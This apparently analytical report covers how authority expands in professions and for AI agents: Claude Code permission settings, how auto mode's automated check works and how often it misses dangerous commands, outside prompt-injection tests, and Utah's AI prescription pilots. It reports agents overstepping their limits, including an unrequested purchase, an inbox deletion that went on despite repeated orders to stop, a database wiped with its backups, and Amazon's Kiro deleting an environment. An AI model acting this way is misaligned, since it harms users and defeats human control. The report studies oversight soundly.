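Justice Kennedy reasoned that people who compete in a market may confuse their own interests with the public's, even when they mean well. A board controlled by such people has immunity only if it is carrying out a clear state policy to restrict competition and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. Nobody had supervised the dental board's letters, and North Carolina's dentistry statute did not mention teeth whitening.

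Justice Alito, dissenting, wrote that the board was plainly part of the state, and that states had put practitioners in charge of medical and dental boards for more than a century. He also complained that the majority had not explained how many practitioners it takes to control a board. His concern about expertise is serious, because replacing the dentists would leave fewer board members who understand what can go wrong.

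The ruling left legislatures free to require physician supervision by statute, and it bears mainly on what boards do on their own. In 2026, Georgia's medical board decided that nurse practitioners could not pay their supervising physicians. That decision could raise the question of immunity if practising physicians control the board and no state official reviews its decisions, but immunity would matter only if the decision otherwise broke competition law. The Missouri medical board threatened the nurses in *Sermchief* three decades before the ruling, and they had to rely on the state's nursing statute.

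### Safety and access as arguments

The dental case is strong evidence for the claim that established professions use safety to keep out rivals, since the dentists' own complaints were mostly about price. The disputes behind the longest sunrise reports, and physicians' campaign spending, also support this claim. But a profession that benefits from a restriction may still be right about the danger. The later VA study would have given some support to any physicians who warned that results from primary care would not carry over to emergency departments. Reviewers should ask whether a proposed restriction would reduce the harm its supporters describe. Missouri's rule that a nurse practitioner work within 30 miles of her collaborating physician, for example, does little for a patient if the physician never looks at the patient's records.

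Supporters of expansion can similarly use access to make close questions about safety seem unnecessary. In Nebraska, a general statement about rural access satisfied two of the six criteria. In California, the 2013 bill's author said that 52% of counties had no accessible abortion provider, while an opposing group said that only 1% of women lived in a county without one. The two sides may have defined a provider differently, and counties without one may have few residents. The number of women who received care late or not at all would have been a better measure.

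Better access can still justify some additional risk. In California, a woman who could not get an early appointment might need a more complicated procedure later. To weigh access against risk, a reviewer needs to estimate separately how many people would gain care and how many more would be harmed. The pilot produced good data on complications, but its main safety study did not measure how many women would otherwise have waited.

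The table gives each body's main effect on the expansion of authority. It includes the courts, which could act without waiting for a legislature.

| Body | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State sunrise reviewers | Delayed new licences; shaped some wider scopes | Nebraska's extra training for fluoroscopy |
| Connecticut committees | Shaped and legitimized | Hearing both sides before the 2014 law on nurse practitioners |
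| Ontario's advisory council | Legitimized | The review before the 2009 law |
| Crown reviews | Shaped and legitimized, through narrow first steps | A limited list, then two tiers of prescriber |
| California pilots | Delayed, shaped and legitimized | More than eight years from application to law |
| Institute of Medicine | Legitimized | *The Future of Nursing* |
| Federal Trade Commission | Legitimized; restrained boards | Letters to states; the dental board case |
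| Medical and dental boards | Delayed or reversed | Idaho's joint rules; Georgia's ban on paying supervisors |
| State supreme courts | Legitimized or reversed | *Sermchief*; the closure of Washington's paralegal licence |

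## Are people giving AI agents wider permissions as they use them?

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seem to give it wider permissions over time. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, and many users save rules that allow almost anything the agent might do. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many customers, so an agent's authority can now widen without its user deciding anything. Nearly all the usage data comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results, and most of it concerns programming.

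### From a proposed command to a decision

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent begins with a tool call to run the project's tests using the command "npm test". According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks the command against the user's saved deny rules first, then "ask" rules, which require asking the user for approval, and then allow rules. The first matching rule decides the outcome, so a user with a deny rule against every command for a cloud service cannot make an exception for a harmless one by adding an allow rule.

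If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, commands that only read files mostly run without a prompt. For "npm test", the programmer sees the command and four options:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with "npm test";
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts;
- no.

Two of these options do more than approve the tests. The second saves an allow-rule that also applies in later sessions on the same project. The third, which is offered only sometimes, turns off most prompts for the rest of the session. Almost every prompt therefore lets the programmer give the agent lasting authority.

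In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the programmer's place. According to Anthropic, saved rules still apply first, but the software suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Reading files and editing those in the project folder usually need no review. Most other actions go to the automated check, which receives the programmer's messages, most of the agent's earlier tool calls and the project's standing instructions. By default, it blocks actions such as releasing changes to a live system or permanently deleting files that existed before the session. The agent is told why an action was blocked and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the programmer for approval.

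The check also considers the user's written restrictions. If she tells the agent not to publish changes, the check treats this as a reason to block publication until she lifts the restriction. In auto mode, a written instruction can affect what the software permits as well as what the model attempts. But the check looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, and it can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always hold.

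### Experience and automatic approval

The best evidence that permissions widen with use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

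Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. A beginner approves each action and has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people mostly interrupted for reasons other than danger, most commonly to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruptions therefore show that experienced users pay attention to the work, but not that they would notice a harmful command.

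The rise in automatic approval may also overstate how much individual users changed. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to switch to the setting they had always wanted. The data covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and only very heavy users could have reached 750 sessions by early 2026. If heavy users preferred automatic approval from the start, the average would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show how much they changed.

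The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

Some of the increase in permissions looks like earned trust. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

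Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. An instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so the agent did more on its own for people who were better at directing it. Claude rated both the expertise and the success.

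The range of tasks also widened. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in that work can affect a live service, whereas a programmer can often catch a mistake in new code by testing it.

Supervision also seems to be lighter for harder work. In the February study, Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible, but nearly half of all calls were in software engineering. The irreversible share may be higher for agents that handle medical or financial work.

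### Habitual approval and broad rules

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention.

A 97% approval rate does not prove this by itself, since most of the commands may be harmless. A better sign is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting a job, so they were willing to refuse when they had a whole plan to consider. They may also have had more to object to, since a plan involves many more choices than a single command.

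Users' settings are stronger evidence that authority on paper has widened. In June 2026, Anthropic found that:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer;
- 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command;
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

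Many of the allow-rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule. The share of all active users who had given the agent almost unlimited authority to run commands could therefore be either nearly half or about a quarter. Anthropic says the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

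Someone who creates a rule allowing Python may only want the agent to stop asking about her own scripts. But the rule also lets it delete her files or send them elsewhere, because a Python program can do both. A narrower rule would have prompted her more often.

Companies also face pressure to give agents wider permissions. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the manager responsible describes how tedious it was to maintain lists of approved commands before the company adopted auto mode.

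### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people read permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

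The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command the other missed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

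If the testers had also reviewed the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, they would have stopped only six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an automated check safe by having a person approve its results.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They missed most of these commands even at the start, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

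The result probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Someone working on her company's payment system might read more closely, but she would have to be several times as attentive to match the automated check. A vendor's interest in the outcome could hardly explain such a large gap on its own.

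### Automatic approval becomes the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Large organizations and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organizations using its settings for protected health information.

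Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though the software might ask them once whether to switch. Everyone else got a notice and a new starting mode. Since August, those users have had to act to keep the level of supervision that used to be the default. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

Whether this widened the agent's authority depends on how someone worked before.

| Earlier habit | What auto mode changes |
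|---|---|
| Read every prompt carefully | The automated check reviews most of the actions she used to approve |
| Approved prompts without reading them | The check blocks many dangerous commands that she would have approved |
| Saved very broad allow-rules | The software suspends the broadest rules, and the check reviews those commands |
| Bypassed permission checks | The check reviews her commands, but only if she switches |

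Auto mode gives the agent less authority than the last two groups had already granted, which is a good argument for it. Careful users lose the most supervision over the agent, and they are also the most likely to notice the change and switch back.

Auto mode also discourages Claude Code from stopping to ask for clarification, which Anthropic had called an important form of oversight in February. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code had stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The tests with dangerous commands do not show whether discouraging these questions leads the agent to misunderstand more tasks.

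### How strong the safety evidence is

Anthropic also compared real manual and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

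This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would look safer among the flagged sessions without being safer overall.

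Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, some of which it kept secret from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text in the material an agent reads could turn it against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

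*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from before the August changes, used tasks whose permitted scope was unclear. It found that the check missed a far larger share of overreaching actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because the agent could do damage by editing files, which the check did not review. The check still doesn't review most edits inside the project folder.

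Auto mode is probably safer than permission prompts for people who approve almost everything, and almost certainly safer than no checks at all. The case for it is weaker for careful reviewers and for tasks where the danger comes from an ambiguous instruction. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Safe commands and suitable authority

Checking each of an agent's actions, even very well, does not settle how much authority the agent should have. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. A hospital that checks every prescription a nurse writes still has to decide which drugs she may prescribe. Similarly, an employer has to decide whether an agent should have access to customer records at all, however reliably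 software screens what it does with them.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode compared the action with the request and caught the mismatch. If the employee had asked for the administrative role by name, the check might well have allowed it, because a sufficiently specific approval can clear many blocks. Her employer would have to decide whether she should be able to grant that role.

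People also still decide what the check treats as trusted. According to Anthropic, organizations can mark code repositories, storage and internet domains as trusted so that the check stops blocking routine work. Each addition gives the agent more places to act without being blocked. The check reviews actions one at a time, and nobody has to review all the grants together unless the organization sets a permission ceiling or makes its grants expire.

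Better screening may also encourage people to delegate more. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more code changes, though people keen enough to use it may have been more productive anyway. If a check halved the harm per action but people then let agents take twice as many actions, the total harm would stay the same. People might accept that in exchange for the extra work done.

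### Other vendors and consumer agents

OpenAI has a similar system for its programming agent, Codex. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an Auto-review feature in which a separate agent gives final approval for actions at the edge of Codex's authority. At least two large vendors therefore now let a model give approvals that a person used to give.

Similar designs can produce different results. In the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result, so the figure may be out of date. OpenAI does not seem to have published data on how its users' permissions change with experience, and the pattern among Anthropic's users may not hold for OpenAI's.

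For agents that handle email and payments, the evidence is mostly individual incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. He had asked only for information, but the agent could make the purchase because it already had the means to pay.

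An agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw started deleting the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut it down. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 messages.

Her experience complicates the argument that experienced users can safely replace approval with monitoring. Monitoring works only if the person notices in time and the agent stops when told. In another case, a programming agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues identified 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects. In 54 of them, the agent had a high degree of autonomy.

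None of these incidents shows that consumers widen an agent's permissions as they get used to it. A pilot programme described by Anthropic (2026) comes slightly closer to showing this. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab analyzed conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 and found that people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo in over half of them. People still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. They trusted Claude with important work, but mostly as an adviser or drafter whose output they could change before using it.

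### Overextended authority in incident records

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 overlapping types. One type, "overextension of delegated authority", covers permissions or decisions that people delegated for one purpose and that gradually extended into broader activities. Of the 695 incidents, 44 (about 6%) fit this type. The agent led the work in 28 of them, and a person was involved at each step in the other 16. Two researchers who independently coded a sample of incidents agreed closely on which ones belonged in this category.

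Many more incidents, 261, involved "boundary violation", in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for in the current task, as in the egg purchase. Overextension is closer to the gradual widening seen in nursing and pharmacy, because an earlier permission carries over into a new situation.

In many of these cases, though, nobody decided to trust the agent more. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, could still retrieve copies of material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

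The 44 incidents show that overextension happens but not how common it is. Journalists and volunteers record failures that come to public attention, so the databases miss failures that nobody notices or that a company fixes quietly. Overextension appears in 12% of the high-autonomy incidents and 4% of the others, but Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from such differences. Greater autonomy may not be the cause, since high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, when agents were more capable and had access to more systems.

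### Amazon's Kiro

One of the 44 cases involved Kiro, a programming agent that Amazon makes and uses. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, failed in mainland China for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro change a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and that the outages it caused were "small but entirely foreseeable".

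Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any programming tool or by hand. The only service that failed was a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

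The two accounts differ on what to blame, but they are largely compatible on how the agent came to have so much authority. Kiro acted through an engineer's role, which allowed more than people at Amazon realized. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times report, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. Wang and colleagues follow this version when they write that Kiro bypassed the two-person rule. Amazon's statement does not mention an existing rule, but says the company has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

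Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But a company may give an engineer broad permissions because it trusts her to know when not to use them, and an agent that inherits those permissions may not have the same judgement. The national guidelines on nursing delegation address this by having the nurse check that the person is right for the task.

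It is less clear whether this was part of a pattern. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. If engineers had already seen one such failure and carried on because the damage was small, this would resemble the normalization of deviance, but the public accounts do not establish that they did. After the December outage, Amazon did the opposite and tightened supervision by adding peer review.

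Another dispute followed in March 2026 over failures on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal page. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. If Amazon's account is correct, a person decided to follow the advice and made the change, so that incident is not an example of an agent with too much authority.

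## What happened when Utah let AI systems renew and write prescriptions?

An AI system needs the state's permission to prescribe drugs, whereas a programmer or an employer can expand what a coding agent may do. In January 2026, Utah became the first U.S. state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. In October, it approved another company's system that can write new prescriptions. By then the state had published only five months of results from the first system, and physicians were probably still approving each of its renewals.

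### The waiver

Utah's AI office, its licensing division and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on January 6 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state promised to track safety, cost and patient access and to publish the findings. Doctronic's system is allowed to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions, but not to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

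The case for a trial was reasonable. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), a Stanford professor of health policy and law points out that many long-term prescriptions change little over time. Patients may struggle to afford or reach an appointment, and prescribers aren't paid for the renewals they handle by email.

The waiver suspended state rules for a limited time without changing the law. A 2024 statute lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy do this if the agency that enforces the rules agrees. The rules suspended for Doctronic concern licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The office's agreement also excuses Doctronic's system from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make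 them available to patients.

Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". Legislators usually voted on each expansion of what nurse practitioners and pharmacists could do, but in Utah they voted once to let officials waive rules, and officials have done so for one company after another.

A state waiver cannot suspend federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

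### How a renewal works

Suppose the patient who has run out of lisinopril refills lives in Utah. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside company and photographs her pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers, then checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

Otherwise, the system asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects she has had, and what else she takes. It also asks about allergies and recent illness. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal. She can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

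Physicians approve each renewal beforehand in phase 1, review each one afterwards in phase 2 and check only a monthly sample in phase 3. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal decision for the 1,000 patients in phase 2, although Fierce Healthcare later described that phase as a 10% sample.

### The 250 threshold

Under the signed agreement, phase 1 was to cover 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they took. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in *each drug class*. The company may have told reporters about a stricter practice of its own.

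The state has since changed the rule to something close to what Axios described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now becomes eligible for phase 2 after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move.

The new rule is much safer because, under the old one, results from 250 patients with high blood pressure could have been enough to allow automatic renewals of antidepressants and blood thinners. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can move to phase 2. But 250 reviews without a serious error would rule out only a serious error rate above about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

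The agreement also sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with the system before phase 2 can begin. Doctronic only has to report the rate, so the office can decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### A second company, and a call to stop

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. The office wrote in a public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where physicians disagreed with the system as a "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

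By April 8, the state had signed an agreement with a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The drug list is narrower than Doctronic's and excludes antipsychotics. The system must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy. This agreement does set pass marks: physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two pilots.

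Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, eight physicians and three physician assistants, asked the state on April 20 to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started, and they worried that patients who kept renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the licensing division (DOPL) and the AI office (OAIP) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. They also wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share data and to seek the board's views on future proposals.

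The reply answered the board's concern about immediate danger reasonably well, since a suspension during phase 1 would have protected few patients. It was less convincing about the later phases, when physicians would no longer see each renewal first. It also did not explain why the state had left out the board that licenses physicians.

The two sides described the pilot's oversight differently. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. This is compatible with the state's account, because the medical professionals had advised on the plan but did not run the programme. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board but was speaking for himself, said the state had in effect told the board's members, "you don't have a say in it".

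The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the licensing board, lists a broader advisory group that includes several physicians, a pharmacist, a state legislator, an investor and Mello, who has criticized the pilot. The slides do not show which of them, if any, advised the state before the launch.

### What the objections changed

Although the board did not get its suspension, criticism from clinicians made the pilot stricter. In its memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up specific concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. It proposed:

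- removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat;
- asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, and sending anyone with a warning sign to a physician;
- requiring a physician visit at about 90 days for patients on those drugs;
- banning automatic renewal of short courses of steroids.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

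The office was more lenient about medical records. It acknowledged that a full record is most useful for long-term conditions, the pilot's main subject. But it recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also reasoned that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. However, the list included several blood thinners and a diuretic, and in the same memorandum the office asked for current test results before the system renewed them.

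Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, have since come off the list. Clinicians had reviewed the original list before launch, so the changes suggest the licensing boards could have found real problems if the state had asked them earlier. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

### The first five months

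Utah published its first data in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to physicians who worked for Doctronic, for example because the patient needed a new lab test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases.

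Both articles report that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. Of every 100 recommendations, the physician wanted more information on the other nine, and a second physician considered about six of those nine appropriate to renew. Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which adds those six to the 91.

The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second physician checked only the cases where the first had disagreed with the system, so her opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If she had also checked the 91 approvals, she would probably have questioned some of them.

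Physicians agreed with 69% of the system's decisions to refer a patient and thought the other 31% overly cautious. Across both kinds of decision, the agreement rate was about 85%. Many of the disagreements were on the safe side, because the patient saw a physician who might not have been needed.

These figures are some evidence that the physicians were reading the cases, since they questioned both renewals and referrals. They could still have missed serious errors. The state could test for this by placing deliberate mistakes among the cases. According to the state's slides, physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians can agree and both be wrong, especially if both rely on the information the AI gathered. The published results do not show how patients fared afterwards.

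The figures also show why a pass mark needs a precise definition. Doctronic's results on the two measures, 91% and 97%, would both miss Legion's requirement of more than 98%. A later pilot requires 95%, which Doctronic would meet with the 97% result but not the 91% one.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would expand what the system does in practice without changing its contract, drug list or phase. The state called the system's current caution appropriate and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it. TechTarget reports that Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

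### Doctronic's current phase

Doctronic was still in phase 1 in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare, although the company had expected in July to move to fully automated renewals soon. In late October, the AI office still said in its published answers that phase 2 needed its approval, and it did not say it had given that approval, so Doctronic is probably still in phase 1.

The original 12-month term also ended in October. The office said it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot. On December 1, the website Nonalgorithmic wrote that the pilot was still running under an agreement, so the state has probably extended it.

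### New prescriptions from another company

In October, Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will provide assessments and exercises for physical therapy. The largest change is at Nolla Health, whose system will diagnose acne and prescribe for it, starting at $4.99 a month. It is the first AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

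Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A mistake with these treatments would usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner. But Nolla's system has to diagnose the patient, whereas Doctronic's starts from a clinician's earlier decision.

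Nolla's supervision is stricter than Doctronic's at first:

| Stage | What physicians review | What Nolla must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent physicians approve every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops, over hundreds of cases |
| 2 | Weekly review after prescriptions go out | Not stated in the office's summary |
| 3 | At least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement | No later stage |

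The company must report a serious harm or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. California's officials could also end a pilot over poor results, but Utah's rule restores full supervision immediately.

The approvals widened what Utah allows AI systems to do, but not what Doctronic's system may do. Nurse practitioners, by contrast, gained tasks as a single occupation over decades. Nolla had not earned its authority through good results on renewals, and Doctronic's results provide little evidence about whether another company's software can recognize acne. The two cases are connected because officials had already created a process for granting waivers, and companies were seeking to use it. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

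Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah will also have outside evaluators examine new proposals before approval, in addition to the clinicians and the medical board's working group. Auditing firms and academic health organizations are also to check decision records from pilots such as Nolla's and test the safeguards. The office approves the evaluators who vet proposals. Their independence will depend partly on who pays them and whether they can publish unfavourable results.

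### The draft law's test of meaningful review

On November 24, the AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation for 2027 and invited comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

- an *assistive* system may suggest a diagnosis or draft a note, but a licensed provider decides before anything happens to the patient;
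- a *directive* system follows an approved protocol and acts before a provider has checked the action;
- an *integrated autonomous* system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions "without meaningful review".

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. No agreement could waive malpractice liability, and patients could sue the developer of such a system as they would a health care provider.

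A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. The draft also lists five kinds of checking that do not count. The table applies this test to prescription renewals.

| Arrangement | Meaningful review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each renewal first, as in phase 1 | Yes, if she has enough time and information | She judges each case before it reaches the patient |
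| Physician has too many renewals to judge each one | No | Her approval is only a formality |
| Staff confirm only that the form is complete | No | Nobody evaluates the decision |
| Renewal goes out unless a physician stops it | No | Nobody has to make a decision |
| Physician reviews every renewal afterwards, as in phase 2 | No | The patient may already have the drug |
| Physician checks a sample, as in phase 3 | No | Most patients' renewals go unreviewed |

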